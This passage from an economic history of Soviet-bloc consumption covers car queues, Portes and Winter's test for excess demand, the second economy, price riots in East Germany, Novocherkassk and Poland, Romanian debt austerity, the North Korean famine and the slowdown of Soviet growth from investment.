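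Connections could greatly shorten the wait for a car. Polish ministries and industrial associations gave out coupons called *talony*, which let the holder bypass the waiting list. According to an essay on the personal website heltaher, each institution claimed more cars than it was due and came under pressure from people below it who wanted one.

An eleven-year wait means that the factory had about eleven years of deliveries on order, but not all of those buyers wanted a car at once. Families expected to wait, so they ordered long before they needed a car, often in the name of a child who had just turned 18. Many would have ordered later if delivery had been prompt. Although the waiting list is good evidence of how long buyers waited, it is therefore a poor guide to how many more cars the country needed.

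A used Trabant could sell for far more than the list price of a new one, because the buyer did not have to wait for it. In a market economy, such a gap would have made it profitable to build more cars. In East Germany, the extra money went to the used car's seller, and the Zwickau factory still depended on planners for steel and machinery. The planners gave private cars a low priority, and cars earned little from exports. Zwickau's engineers designed successors to the Trabant in the 1960s and 1970s, but the party leadership stopped the projects.

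Buyers could choose to spend their savings on furniture or a holiday instead of a car, but this did not change how many cars the factory made. Rothenberg's imaginary authority ignored what consumers wanted, but it priced its bicycles high enough that nobody had to queue. East German officials set car prices too low to prevent queues, so even people who had chosen a car and had the money for it had to wait.

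### Portes and Winter's test

Households may have waited for cars because too few cars and too many coats were produced, even if there were enough goods in total to match their spending. Waiting lists for cars therefore do not prove that demand exceeded supply overall. The economists Richard Portes and David Winter thought writers on planned economies had assumed this general excess demand without testing for it.

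In *Disequilibrium Estimates for Consumption Goods Markets in Centrally Planned Economies* (1980), Portes and Winter studied Czechoslovakia, East Germany, Hungary and Poland from about the mid-1950s to the mid-1970s. They could not observe how much households wanted to buy or how much planners were willing to supply, only how much households bought. They assumed that this was the smaller of the two amounts:

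actual consumption = min(demand, supply)

If households want to spend 100 and the shops have goods worth 90, they buy 90 and involuntarily save 10. If the shops have goods worth 110, households buy 100 and goods worth 10 stay unsold. Portes and Winter wrote one equation for demand, based mainly on income and past saving, and another for supply, based on what planners had to weigh, such as total output and its other uses. They then chose the versions of both equations that made the recorded consumption figures most likely, and used the results to identify which years appeared to have excess demand and which excess supply.

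They found no chronic excess demand for consumer goods as a whole. They estimated that in many years households could have bought more than they did. Studies of Soviet saving from the same period, by Joyce Pickersgill and Gur Ofer, also found no sign that people were saving because they could not spend.

Kornai replied that adding all consumer goods together hides the shortages. Take households that want meat worth 60 and other goods worth 40, in a country whose shops offer meat worth 40 and other goods worth 60. Total demand and total supply are both 100. What the statistician sees depends on what people do when the meat runs out:

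| What households do with the 20 they cannot spend on meat | Total consumption | Involuntary saving |
|---|---|---|
| Save all of it | 80 | 20 |
| Spend half on other goods | 90 | 10 |
| Spend all of it on other goods | 100 | 0 |

In the last row, the totals show no shortage because of forced substitution, even though shoppers got a third less meat than they wanted. The first two rows are a problem for the method because households buy less than both total demand and total supply, which Portes and Winter's equation does not allow.

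Portes accepted that particular goods ran short, but he thought it mattered whether total demand exceeded total supply, because the remedies differ. If households have too much money overall, the government must restrain incomes, raise prices generally or supply more goods. If only the mix of goods is wrong, it can change relative prices and produce, for example, more meat and fewer coats. Kornai doubted that a planned economy could get the mix right for long.

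Later researchers brought the two approaches closer together. Shida's *不足と不均衡* ("Shortage and disequilibrium") describes how both schools came to rely on indirect indicators of shortage, and concludes that those based on shops' stocks work best for the Soviet Union. Kim and Shida think the early Soviet studies used poor data and unsuitable statistical methods, and that work since the late 1990s gives more reliable evidence of shortage. That work does not overturn Portes and Winter's result for the other four countries. But their result reveals little about whether consumers could get what they wanted, because total demand could match total supply even when consumers could not.

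### The second economy

People who could not get something from the state often paid someone privately. The economist Gregory Grossman, as quoted by Kim and Shida, called this the second economy and defined it as activity that is directly for private gain or that people know to be illegal in some significant respect. Some of it was lawful, such as selling vegetables from a family plot at a farm market. But offences under Soviet law included private enterprise, speculation (buying goods to resell at a profit) and practising a handicraft without a certificate (O'Hearn 1980).

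Buyers did influence private production. If tomatoes were expensive in Moscow in March, Georgian growers had a reason to raise more and take them there. Dressmakers sewed what their customers asked for. But private producers could not build car factories in secret, and they often relied on materials stolen from the state. Consumers could get better food, repairs and clothes from private producers, but not more cars or telephone lines.

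Kim (2003), in *Informal economy activities of Soviet households*, used unpublished family budget surveys to estimate the size of the second economy. Between 1969 and 1990 it accounted for 23% of household spending on average, and counting it would add 6.8% to Soviet GNP. The 23% includes food that families grew and ate themselves, but it may miss some illegal purchases, which families had good reason to hide from official interviewers.

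Informal markets varied widely in size by region. According to Kim and Shida's estimates, reported by IQ.HSE, household spending on these markets in Uzbekistan averaged 25.5% of net material product, the Soviet counterpart of GDP, across 1980, 1985 and 1989. This figure excludes home-grown food that families ate themselves, so it is not comparable with Kim's 23%. It includes resold state-made goods, so it does not measure private producers' share of output.

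Economists disagree about whether the informal economy helped the planned one. It gave people somewhere to spend money they would otherwise have tried to spend in state shops. It could also empty those shops, since a manager could earn more by selling his stock illicitly. Kim and Shida compared changes within each of the 15 Soviet republics from 1965 to 1989 and found a two-way association between worse shortages and a larger informal economy. They concluded that the system was unstable, because private trade would gradually replace the planned sector.

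Two things weaken this conclusion. First, Kim and Shida measure shortage as the ratio of household income to the value of goods in state shops. When a shop manager sells shoes privately, measured shortage rises even though someone still gets the shoes. Second, if shortages and private trade had strongly reinforced each other, the second economy's share of household spending should have grown, but Kim's estimates for the whole country show no growth over two decades.

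The second economy may also have kept people working. A worker who cannot buy anything with extra pay may prefer to take time off, which lowers output and leaves even less to buy. Soviet workers could not easily cut their hours, because the state regulated work heavily and punished absence, but they also had a reason to earn more as long as they could spend their pay on things like a farm-market chicken or a private repair.

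## Price riots and the turn to consumer goods in the Soviet bloc, 1953–1981

Stalin's successors began promising households a better life within months of his death in March 1953. They were also releasing prisoners from the labour camps and curbing the political police, so they needed other ways to keep people working and obedient. A quarter-century of low prices and forced deliveries had left farming in a poor state, and the country had almost nine million fewer cows than in 1928.

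### The turn to consumer goods

In August 1953 the prime minister, Georgy Malenkov, announced that industry would supply far more consumer goods within two or three years. The government cut taxes on peasants' plots and raised the price it paid for meat more than fivefold. In Feldman's terms, Malenkov wanted to lower g, the share of new producer goods that goes back into making producer goods. Nikita Khrushchev, who led the party, accused him of neglecting heavy industry and forced him to resign in February 1955, but then made even larger promises to consumers.

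In 1957 Khrushchev promised to end the housing shortage within ten to twelve years. Builders put up five-storey blocks from factory-made panels, and millions of families who had shared a kitchen with strangers got a small flat of their own. According to Soviet statistics, the country built 48 million square metres of housing a year in 1951–55 and 95 million in 1956–60. Construction stayed at about 100 million a year for the next two decades. Most of this improvement does not appear in the household consumption share, because new housing counts as investment.

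In its Programme of October 1961, the Communist Party pledged that the Soviet Union would overtake the United States in output per head by 1970, consume more meat and dairy products than Americans then did, and end its housing shortage by 1980. In *Building communism by numbers*, Fokin, Pivovarov and Brandenberger trace such pledges to unpublished drafts from Stalin's time. A 1947 draft included promises of a forty-hour week and an end to the housing shortage. While editing the 1961 text, Khrushchev warned against promises the party could not keep, but he insisted on the 1970 date.

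Fokin and colleagues read the Programme as a contract by which the leadership bound itself, since anyone could compare the targets with the results. But nobody could enforce it, and the party stayed in power even though consumption remained far below the American level. Soviet citizens ate about 40 kg of meat per person in 1960 and 58 kg in 1980, while Americans had already eaten more than 80 kg in 1960. The émigré economist Igor Birman quotes a CIA study from about twenty years after the Programme that put Soviet consumption per person at less than a third of the American level.

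By American estimates, Soviet consumption per head was about 2.7 times as high in 1980 as in 1950. It grew by about 4% a year in the 1950s, slightly less in the 1960s and under 3% in the 1970s. The CIA's *USSR Review* put growth after 1980 at only about 1% a year.

Households made these gains because the whole economy grew, not because the government invested less. Investment's share of GNP roughly doubled between 1950 and 1980, to about 30%, and defence took another 11–13% in the 1970s by the CIA's revised estimate.

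Hungary turned to consumer goods after a revolution, which Soviet troops crushed in November 1956, killing about 2,500 Hungarians. The new leader, János Kádár, imprisoned thousands of people and had several hundred executed. He also raised wages, did without compulsory farm deliveries and used foreign loans to fill the shops. From 1959 he pushed peasants back into collective farms, but let them earn money from private plots. Hungary was quiet for the next three decades, but it is hard to say how much of this was due to force and how much to consumption.

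### The revolts

Most of the large revolts in the bloc began when a government cut what workers could buy, either by raising food prices or by making them produce more for the same pay.

| | What changed | Who struck | Deaths | What the government conceded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| East Germany, June 1953 | Work norms up by at least 10% | Building workers, then workers in many large plants | 55 to more than 125 | Withdrew the new norms and later cut prices |
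| Novocherkassk, June 1962 | Meat up 30%, butter up 25%, local pay cuts of up to 30% | Locomotive workers | 24, plus 7 executions | More food for the town and a new factory director, but no cut in prices |
| Poland, December 1970 to February 1971 | Food prices up, meat by about 18% on average | Shipyard workers, then textile workers | About 44 | A new party leader, then the old prices |
| Poland, June 1976 | Meat up about 70%, sugar up 100% | Tractor, metal and refinery workers | 2 in an accident during the Radom riot | Withdrew the increases within about a day |
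| Poland, July to August 1980 | More of the better meat went to dearer shops | Aircraft, rail and shipyard workers, then most large plants | None in the strikes | An independent trade union, the right to strike and higher pay |

In the spring of 1953 the East German government raised work norms. A work norm is the output required for standard pay, so a bricklayer who has to lay 110 bricks for the money he used to get for 100 earns 9% less per brick. The government had also put economic pressure on farmers and shopkeepers, whose numbers it wanted to reduce. It reversed those measures in early June on Soviet instructions but kept the higher norms, so almost everyone except industrial workers got relief.

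Building workers in East Berlin struck on 16 June. The government withdrew the norms that afternoon, but by then the strikers wanted free elections as well. More than a million people joined the protests, and Soviet tanks put them down. Afterwards, Moscow stopped taking reparations from East Germany, which left the country with more of its own output.

In Novocherkassk, an industrial town in southern Russia, the locomotive works had been raising its output norms for months when the government announced higher prices for meat and butter. A worker whose pay fell by 30% while the price of meat rose by 30% could buy 46% less meat. When a woman asked the director how they were supposed to afford meat, he reportedly told them to eat liver pasties. Workers went on strike and blocked the railway for more than fourteen hours, partly so that people elsewhere would hear about the strike.

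The next day thousands marched into the city centre carrying portraits of Lenin and occupied the party headquarters, and troops opened fire. Officials had the dead buried secretly in distant cemeteries and made those who buried them sign pledges of silence. Soviet newspapers did not report the shootings until 1988. Prices had risen across the country, but only Novocherkassk had a strike on this scale, so higher prices alone were not enough to cause one.

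Poland's government had already shot strikers in Poznań in 1956. In December 1970, it raised food prices less than two weeks before Christmas. Shipyard workers in the Baltic ports marched on party offices and set some on fire. In Gdynia, a deputy prime minister asked workers on television to return to work, and soldiers fired on them as they headed to the shipyard. The party replaced its leader, Władysław Gomułka, with Edward Gierek, who at first kept the higher prices. He restored the old prices in February 1971, after textile workers in Łódź, most of them women, went on strike. No one was shot in that strike, but Gierek presumably gave way because of the earlier violence on the coast.

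In June 1976 Gierek's government tried again to raise prices, this time by much more. Workers at the Ursus tractor plant near Warsaw stopped trains on a main line, and a crowd in Radom burned the party building. The government withdrew the increases at once, but the police beat prisoners and managers sacked thousands of strikers. Intellectuals formed a committee to help these workers, and some of the workers in contact with it helped to organize the strikes of 1980.

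In July 1980 the government raised meat prices less directly. It kept the official price the same but sent more of the good cuts to shops that charged about twice as much. By mid-July some 50,000 people in and around Lublin were on strike. In August workers at the Gdańsk shipyard stopped work, and their strike committee refused to settle for a local pay rise. The agreement of 31 August allowed an independent union, Solidarity, which soon had almost ten million members.

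### Cheap food and foreign debt

After Novocherkassk, the Soviet government did not raise the prices of basic foods again until 1991. It kept raising the prices it paid farms, so it had to cover a growing loss. For example, if a kilo of meat costs the state 3 roubles to buy and process, and shops sell it for 2, the subsidy on 10 kilos is 10 roubles. If the cost then rises to 4 roubles and people eat 20 kilos, the subsidy quadruples to 40 roubles, although consumption has only doubled.

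By the early 1980s, agricultural subsidies cost about 40 billion roubles a year, or roughly 12% of the state budget. In the 1930s, by contrast, the turnover tax had made food a large source of revenue.

Meat still ran short in most provincial towns because wages rose while prices did not. The government supplied Moscow and Leningrad better, so people travelled there on what they called "sausage trains".

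To produce more meat, the Soviet Union needed more animal feed than its farms could grow. Stalin's government had exported grain even during the famine of 1932–33, but after the bad harvest of 1963 the government bought about 10 million tons abroad and paid partly in gold. In 1981/82 it imported more than 40 million tons, much of it for livestock, and paid largely with oil revenue.

Poland had little oil to sell, so Gierek used foreign loans to raise consumption and investment together. Between 1971 and 1975 real wages rose by about 40% and investment roughly doubled. New factories with western equipment were supposed to earn the money to repay the loans. Many opened late or made goods that western customers did not want, and the debt rose from about $1 billion in 1970 to some $25 billion in 1980. By then Poland was spending most of its earnings from exports to the West on interest and repayments,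 and was exporting ham to help meet them while its own shops ran out of meat.

Phenomenal World's *The Triumph of Broken Promises* reviews a book by the historian Fritz Bartel, who argues that governments in East and West faced similar economic problems in these years and had to break promises to their citizens. This was harder for communist governments. When bread prices rise in a market economy, people may blame the baker, the weather or foreign suppliers. In Poland the government set the price and announced it to the whole country on one evening, so the next morning every worker had the same grievance and knew who was responsible. Yet Hungary raised food prices by about a fifth in 1979 without riots. Its shops were better stocked, which suggests that people reacted to more than the price.

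### The social contract and its critics

Many western scholars explained the long quiet between these revolts as the result of a bargain. *The Social Contract Revisited* (Cook and Dimitrov, 2017) defines it as an implicit exchange in which the regime gave citizens secure jobs, social services, subsidized housing and consumer goods, and they stayed quiet in return. Linda Cook's earlier work, *The Soviet social contract and why it failed*, examined the bargain with workers from Leonid Brezhnev's time onward and considered how far it held back Mikhail Gorbachev's reforms.

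James Millar, the economist who disagreed with Ellman about collectivization, called a similar arrangement under Brezhnev the "Little Deal". According to *The Little Deal* in Seventeen Moments in Soviet History, the state also tolerated small private dealing as part of this arrangement, which let people get some of what they wanted themselves.

There is good evidence that rulers believed in such a bargain. They paid enormous subsidies rather than raise the price of meat, and Cook and Dimitrov conclude from newly opened archives that communist leaders catered to consumers to stay in office. It is much harder to show that citizens stayed quiet because of what they received.

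If Soviet citizens tolerated the regime in exchange for rising living standards, unrest should have grown when the state delivered less. Consumption growth fell to about 1% a year after 1980, but the first great wave of strikes came only in 1989, when miners walked out over pay, food and a lack of soap. By then Gorbachev had made protest far less dangerous. The delay fits repression better than it fits such a bargain, although people may also take years to notice that their lives have stopped improving.

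Poland is also a problem for the simple version of the thesis. Its workers struck in 1976 after five years of rapid real wage growth. Higher consumption had not made them accept a cut, and may have made them less willing to. The thesis fits this case better if the bargain was that the state would not take away what people already had.

In *The Rise, Fall and Post-Soviet Transformation of the Rural Social Contract*, Wegren found that Russian villagers stayed politically quiet in the 1990s even though state support shrank and their living standards plunged. He concluded that a new social contract had replaced the old one. But if people stay quiet whether or not the state provides for them, the idea of a contract explains very little unless researchers can identify its terms without looking at whether people protested.

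Critics also object to what the thesis implies about citizens. A review in H-Soz-Kult, a German forum for historians, complains that accounts of what people gained from the Soviet system often suggest that they let themselves be bought. People had other reasons to keep quiet. Many factories owned their workers' flats, so a worker who made trouble could lose his home as well as his job. Surveys found that even people who emigrated under Brezhnev still held some basic Soviet values. Reid (2002) argues that the post-Stalin state influenced people by shaping their tastes and habits at home, as well as through what it gave them.

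According to RFE/RL, the American-funded broadcaster, the historian Vladimir Kozlov used Soviet prosecutors' files and Interior Ministry reports to document far more protest than outsiders had known about. Censorship hid these protests from foreigners and from Soviet workers who might have copied them.

Consumption and repression probably depended on each other. Cheap food left the police with fewer people willing to risk protesting, and the threat of prison let the state leave some demands unmet. The revolts show that the consumption floor, the level below which people rebelled, was well above subsistence, because nobody in Gdańsk in 1970 was starving. But that level depended on what people had come to expect and how easily they could organize, and estimates of calories or real wages would not have predicted it.

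### Where the strikers' power came from

People angry about prices forced these concessions because they could stop a shipyard or a railway and might draw the rest of the country into a strike, not because they refused to buy. A boycott of meat would have helped the treasury, which lost money on every kilo it sold.

Large plants made it easier for workers to protest together. The Novocherkassk works had about 13,000 employees, and two workers drew a crowd of thousands by sounding the factory siren. A two-day strike there reduced Soviet output very little, but Moscow sent some of its most senior leaders because it feared that the strike would spread and because some of the first soldiers on the scene had seemed reluctant to act against the crowd. Pensioners lost at least as much as workers from higher food prices, but no government made concessions in response to protests by pensioners alone.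 They did benefit from the price freezes that workers won.

Polish strikers learned to use this position better. In 1970 they had marched into the streets, where soldiers could shoot them, but in 1980 they locked themselves inside the shipyard, so the government could remove them only by storming one of its most valuable plants. Strike committees from other workplaces sent delegates to Gdańsk, which made it difficult for the government to buy off one factory at a time.

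Polish workers could force the government to withdraw price increases only while they could coordinate. On 13 December 1981 the government imposed martial law, cut the telephone lines, arrested Solidarity's leaders and put key factories under military discipline. Police killed nine miners while breaking a strike at the Wujek colliery. In February 1982 the government more than tripled food prices on average and did not reverse the increase, though it was far larger than any it had withdrawn before.

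## Austerity in Romania and famine in North Korea, 1981–1998

Romania in the 1980s and North Korea in the 1990s cut household consumption without achieving sustained growth. Romania's government wanted to repay its foreign debt, while North Korea's was trying to supply its army and capital city as the economy shrank. These cases can't show whether holding consumption down eventually brings benefits, but they do show how severely a government can restrict it. Nicolae Ceaușescu lost power even though Romania had no famine, while Kim Jong Il's government stayed in power through North Korea's.

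### Romania's foreign debt

Romania doubled its oil-refining capacity in the 1970s, although its own wells were running down. It imported crude oil, refined it and sold much of the fuel for dollars and other hard currency. Its oil bill rose from about $500 million in 1975 to $3.8 billion in 1980 (Georgescu 2023, *The strange case of Romania's Nicolae Ceaușescu*). Some refined products then sold for up to $25 a ton less than the crude had cost, but the government kept the refineries running because it needed the dollars.

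Commercial banks had supplied about two thirds of the roughly $10 billion Romania owed in 1980, at interest rates that moved with the market. Each extra percentage point therefore cost the country about $67 million a year, and rates reached double digits after the American central bank tightened credit in late 1979. Georgescu's figures for the debt, in billions of dollars, are:

| 1975 | 1978 | 1981 | 1984 | 1987 | 1988 | 1989 |
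|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2.0 | 5.2 | 10.6 | 7.4 | 6.3 | 2.1 | 0.2 |

Western banks stopped lending to Romania in 1981, partly because they feared it would follow Poland into default. From 1982 creditors agreed to spread the repayments over about six years. Poland and Hungary used similar agreements to reduce their imports gradually. Ceaușescu instead announced in December 1982 that Romania would halve its debt by the end of 1985 and pay off the rest in the next two or three years. By Georgescu's figures Romania missed the first target, but it made its last payment in March 1989.

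Households would have suffered even if Romania had repaid its debt more slowly, because it could no longer borrow to cover a trade deficit and the International Monetary Fund wanted debtor countries to raise food and gas prices. But Ceaușescu chose to repay much faster than his creditors required. The CIA's *Romania*, written while he was in power, says that he felt humiliated by their terms and wanted to end foreign interference. *Sovereign Debt, Austerity, and Regime Change* (Ban 2012) argues that he took the crisis as proof that a country could not borrow to develop and still make its own policy. *Austerity without Neoliberals* (Capotescu, Sanchez-Sibony and Teixeira 2022) likewise describes Romanian austerity as a way to pursue national independence.

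### Food, heat and light

Romania repaid its debt by exporting more than it imported. Its trade surpluses in 1981–89 totaled about $19 billion, far more than the debt. Most of the difference presumably went to interest. Romania also sold on credit to oil producers and poorer countries, which still owed it $2.5–3 billion in 1988.

Romania's government sold so much food abroad that bread, meat, fruit and vegetables ran short at home. It rationed bread, sugar, cooking oil and petrol, and punished people who hoarded food. In June 1982 it raised energy prices by 20%. According to Country Studies, the government allowed each flat a single 40-watt bulb and sent squads to check that people were not overheating their homes. Ceaușescu promoted a "scientific" diet with less meat, much as Nazi propaganda had promoted fish and jam.

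The Archive of the Romanian Revolution of December 1989 (2014) reproduces a 1987 press report that shops sold ham, salami and tinned meat only for hard currency, which Romanians could not legally hold. Pig's feet were among the few meats still sold for ordinary money. The Los Angeles Times (1989) reported that people called them "patriots" because they never left the country.

Official figures for food consumption are unreliable, so it is hard to say how much worse people ate. Life expectancy stayed at about 69 years in the 1980s, while it rose in western Europe. Infant mortality fell only slightly, from about 29 deaths per 1,000 births in 1980 to 27 in 1989. These figures suggest stagnating health rather than famine. Romania also had the highest maternal death rate in Europe, but mainly because Ceaușescu had banned most abortions and many women died from illegal ones.

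The austerity did little to help industry. Cutting imports deprived factories of raw materials and spare parts for their western machines. Georgescu credits Romania with some success in making its own machine tools, but considers the attempt to replace imports a failure overall. The Wilson Center's *Romania's Draconian Economic Policies*, a declassified CIA assessment, estimates that industrial output grew by only about 1% a year between 1985 and 1988. It adds that only Albania had lower living standards in eastern Europe.

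Some of what Romanian households gave up went into projects that produced very little. A steelworks at Călărași and a canal from the Danube to the Black Sea cost about $2 billion each, together more than a third of the country's peak debt, and were partly financed with foreign loans. The canal operated at a tenth of its capacity, and the steelworks practically closed after 1990.

### The Braşov revolt

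On 14 November 1987, managers at the Red Flag truck works in Braşov cut wages sharply. The next morning, about 200 workers marched towards the local party headquarters, shouting for their pay and against the dictator. Radio Romania International's *The 1987 Revolts of Brasov* notes that the country was holding local elections that day and that the party had already chosen the winners. Others joined the march, and the crowd ransacked the city hall. ENRS's *Brașov rebellion* puts the number of protesters at about 20,000.

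Security forces ended the revolt the same day. Radio România Actualități reports that officers had mingled with the crowd to photograph people and identify them later. Police arrested hundreds, tortured many of them and deported more than 60 workers to other parts of the country. Like the Polish strikes of the 1970s, the Braşov revolt began at a large plant, among workers who shared a grievance over pay. But it did not spread to other cities, and the government kept exporting food.

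### Why Ceaușescu fell

On 16 December 1989, people in the western city of Timișoara gathered to stop the eviction of a Protestant pastor. The protest grew, and troops and police killed dozens of people the next day. By 20 December workers had filled the city centre and the army had returned to its barracks. Ceaușescu called a rally in Bucharest on 21 December and promised higher wages, but the crowd turned on him. The army changed sides the next day, and a firing squad shot him and his wife on 25 December.

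In *Political economy and the ghosts of the past*, Ban and Tamames (2015) attribute the fall to the debt crisis, austerity and changes in Moscow. They argue that once the government stopped providing for people's basic needs, it had only nationalism and force to keep workers in check. This is consistent with industrial workers joining a protest that had begun over a pastor, and with Ceaușescu's late offer of a pay rise.

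Austerity alone does not explain when Ceaușescu fell. The East German and Czechoslovak governments gave way a few weeks earlier, although their people lived much better than Romanians. Albania's communist government outlasted his, although Albanians were poorer. The Soviet decision not to rescue its allies explains much better why so many governments fell within a few months. Austerity may explain why so few Romanians were willing to defend their government. The CIA's mid-1980s judgment that economic problems did not threaten Ceaușescu's control remained correct for about three years.

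*Theories of Collective Action and Revolution* (2020) argues that underlying conditions explain the collapse better than they explain its timing or manner. Soldiers' decisions mattered more to when and how it happened. *Rewriting the Revolution* (Hall, 2009) finds that the Securitate, the political police, obeyed orders to suppress the protests until the end, while the army tried to reduce its part in the repression and then defected.

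Many Romanians came to believe that plotters inside the party and army had staged a coup. If so, public anger about food and heating mattered less. Ban and Tamames reject this view because of how many people took to the streets and how quickly they formed local revolutionary councils. But even a mass uprising would have been much less likely to succeed if the army had kept shooting.

The new government stopped exporting food and introduced a five-day working week. *Neoliberalism in Translation* (Ban 2011) describes how it raised wages and spent its small hard-currency reserves on consumer imports. Although Romania had no debt, lenders thought it was risky to deal with a country that had cut itself off from international finance, and private foreign loans became available only in 1993.

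### The collapse of North Korea's ration system

North Korea had paid for much of its Soviet oil and machinery with goods or credit, at below world market prices. In 1991 Moscow began to demand hard currency, which North Korea did not have. By 1993 its imports from Russia were about a tenth of their level in the late 1980s. China covered part of the gap for a while, then cut its grain deliveries in 1994.

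Little of mountainous North Korea is suitable for farming, so its farms relied on chemical fertilizer and electric irrigation pumps. Shortages of oil and spare parts reduced the supply of electricity and fertilizer, which reduced the harvest. Factories also made fewer goods for export, so the country could buy even less oil. South Korea's central bank estimated that the North's economy shrank every year from 1990 to 1998, by about 30% in all. The food shortage began before the floods of 1995 and 1996 and the drought of 1997, which made it much worse.

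Most North Korean townspeople got their grain from the Public Distribution System, which sold rations at very low prices. Ration size depended on age and job. The government cut rations in the late 1980s and told people in 1991 to eat only two meals a day. Deliveries to the northeast largely stopped around 1994. By 1997 the average ration was little more than 100 grams a day, or about 350 calories.

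The state also took more from farmers. After the bad harvest of 1995, it cut the annual grain allowance for each member of a farm household from 167 kg to 107 kg. This should have freed 60,000 tons for every million people on the farms, but farmers harvested some of the crop early and hid it, much as Soviet peasants had tried to keep grain from Stalin's collectors.

### Army and capital first

Kim Jong Il took over when his father died in July 1994. He relied increasingly on the army, under a doctrine his government called *songun*, or "military first". The army had first claim on grain, fuel and investment, and it guarded more farms and ran more construction sites. In 1998 a new constitution made the National Defence Commission, which Kim chaired, the most powerful state body. About one North Korean in twenty was in uniform, and many ordinary soldiers still went hungry.

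Pyongyang, the capital, also received more food than other cities. Only people the government considered politically reliable could live there. The northeast had many industrial towns and lay far from the main rice fields. Andrew Natsios, an American aid official, argued in *The Great North Korean Famine* (2001) that the government had in effect abandoned the region. Leaders did choose to keep feeding the army and the capital, but this pattern alone does not prove that they decided to let people in the northeast starve, because a lack of fuel for trains would also have cut deliveries there.

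### How many people died

*The North Korean Famine and Its Demographic Impact* (Goodkind and West, 2001) lists earlier guesses ranging from about 200,000 deaths to 3 million or more. The highest figures came from interviews with refugees in China, many of whom came from the northeastern border provinces. Researchers who interviewed 440 migrants in 1998 estimated that about 12% of the population of one of these provinces had died. Applying that rate to the whole country of 22 million would give 2.6 million deaths, which is probably too high because hunger was worst in the northeast and people from families with many deaths probably had more reason to leave. A column in VoxEU rejects a refugee-based figure of 3.5 million deaths for the same reason.

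Goodkind and West tried two sets of mortality statistics, which gave contradictory results. They then used a 1998 survey of child malnutrition to judge the famine's severity and assumed that deaths followed the pattern of China's 1958–61 famine. This gave an estimate of 600,000 to 1 million deaths. Haggard and Noland use the same range in *Famine in North Korea Redux?* (2008), and calculate that it was 3–5% of the population. The estimate depends on the comparison with China, where the same degree of malnutrition may have led to a different death rate.

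In 2012, Thomas Spoorenberg and Daniel Schwekendiek used a different method, which the 2008 census had made possible. Someone aged 30 in the 1993 census should be 45 in the 2008 census unless they died or left the country. The number of people missing from each age group therefore sets an upper limit on deaths in that group, provided neither census was falsified.

| | Period | Excess deaths |
|---|---|---|
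| Refugee-based estimate cited by VoxEU | 1995–97 | 3.5 million |
| Goodkind and West | 1995–2000 | 600,000 to 1 million |
| VoxEU's own estimate | 1995–2000 | 336,000 |
| Spoorenberg and Schwekendiek, famine only | 1990s | 240,000 to 420,000 |
| Spoorenberg and Schwekendiek, all worsening conditions | 1993–2008 | 600,000 to 850,000 |

Excess deaths are those above the number expected in normal times, so the estimates also depend on the death rate assumed to be normal. In a population of 22 million, raising that rate by 1 per 1,000 removes 110,000 excess deaths over five years. Spoorenberg and Schwekendiek's larger range comes from comparing all 15 years with a scenario in which living conditions had not deteriorated, so it includes people who died after the famine. *Decimation of the North Korean population?* also compares 1993 with 2008 and finds about a million excess deaths. The census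 evidence makes 3 million very unlikely but still leaves a wide range.

### Why North Korea's government survived

North Koreans suffered far more hunger than Romanians, so the severity of deprivation cannot explain why only Ceaușescu fell. The behaviour of the two armies is the most direct explanation. Ceaușescu used conscripts as cheap labour on farms and building sites and trusted the Securitate more. Kim gave his generals more power and supplied the army ahead of everyone else. Even so, in 1995 he broke up an army corps based in the northeast, although accounts differ on whether its officers had planned a coup.

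Foreign governments and aid agencies also gave North Korea food from 1995, and by about 2000 the World Food Programme aimed to feed about a third of the population. The aid saved lives, but it also let the government spend scarce foreign currency on other things. Haggard and Noland's *Famine in North Korea* (2007) shows that commercial food imports fell as aid arrived. Ceaușescu, by contrast, had exported food while Romanians queued for it.

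As rations disappeared, North Koreans sold their belongings, farmed hillsides and traded in informal markets. In a speech of December 1996 that reached South Korea, Kim warned that if people solved the food problem themselves, farmers and merchants would prosper and the party could collapse as it had in Poland and Czechoslovakia. In the short run, the markets probably helped him. Families looking for food had little time to organize protests, and they could blame traders for the price of rice. In Romania nearly everyone depended on state shops, so people knew to blame the state for shortages.

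Romanians could also hear foreign radio, and many watched television from neighbouring countries. They knew that other communist governments had fallen, and news of the shootings in Timişoara spread within days. North Korean radios received only state stations unless their owners altered them, and people needed permits to travel between provinces. China, North Korea's most important remaining ally, did not want the North Korean government to fall.

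The two governments also differed in how much they needed the people they deprived. Romania's exports depended on workers at truck plants, refineries and chemical works, so a general strike would have cut the government's income and challenged its authority. Many factories in northeastern North Korea had already stopped for lack of power and materials, so their workers could not threaten to stop production, and the government lost little output when they starved. It still needed farmers, soldiers, police and officials, and made more effort to keep most of them alive.

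## Growth by accumulation in the Soviet Union and East Asia, 1950s–1990s

The postwar Soviet Union, South Korea, Taiwan and Singapore raised investment and grew quickly for decades, unlike Romania in the 1980s and North Korea in the 1990s. Soviet growth then slowed, while the three East Asian economies became rich.

### Why growth from investment slows

If the number of workers stays the same, each added machine eventually adds less output than the one before. The first bulldozer on a building site makes a big difference, but the thirteenth may make hardly any. Economists call this diminishing returns to capital.

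Krugman's *The Myth of Asia's Miracle* (1994) gives an example in which each worker starts with $10,000 of equipment and produces $10,000 a year. The country invests 20% of its output, and new equipment earns 40% a year. The first year's investment of $2,000 per worker raises output by $800, or 8%. By the time equipment per worker has doubled, output per worker has reached $14,000 and investment $2,800. If new equipment now earns only 25%, that investment adds $700, and growth falls to 5%.

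In this example, growth equals the investment rate multiplied by the return. To grow at 8%, the country must invest 32% of its output when the return is 25%, and 53% when the return is 15%. If the return keeps falling, a government that relies on accumulation alone has to keep cutting consumption's share of output to maintain its growth rate. Wear and tear slows growth further, as in Feldman's model. If a twentieth of the equipment wears out each year, growth in this example falls from 5% to 3.2%.

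An economy can escape this limit by getting more out of the same workers and machines. Growth accounting tries to measure how much of this happens:

growth of output = a × growth of capital + (1 − a) × growth of labour + growth of total factor productivity

Here *a* is the share of output that goes to the owners of capital, and the last term is whatever remains. Nobody in the Soviet Union earned a market return on capital, so researchers had to use values of *a* from market economies. Simon, in *On the Soviet-American Macroeconomic Competition*, uses one third for both countries. Errors in *a*, or in the figures for output and capital, end up in the productivity estimate.

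### The Soviet slowdown

Soviet output grew by 5.7% a year in the 1950s, 5.2% in the 1960s and only 2.0% in 1980–85, according to figures in Allen (2001), in *The rise and decline of the Soviet economy*. Investment kept rising. Popov (2006), in *Life Cycle of the Centrally Planned Economy*, puts it at 15% of GDP in 1950, under 25% in 1960 and over 30% in 1985. Allen's figures start higher, at 22% in 1950, and reach 35% in 1989. Popov also gives these annual growth rates:

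| | 1950–59 | 1960–69 | 1970–79 | 1980–87 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
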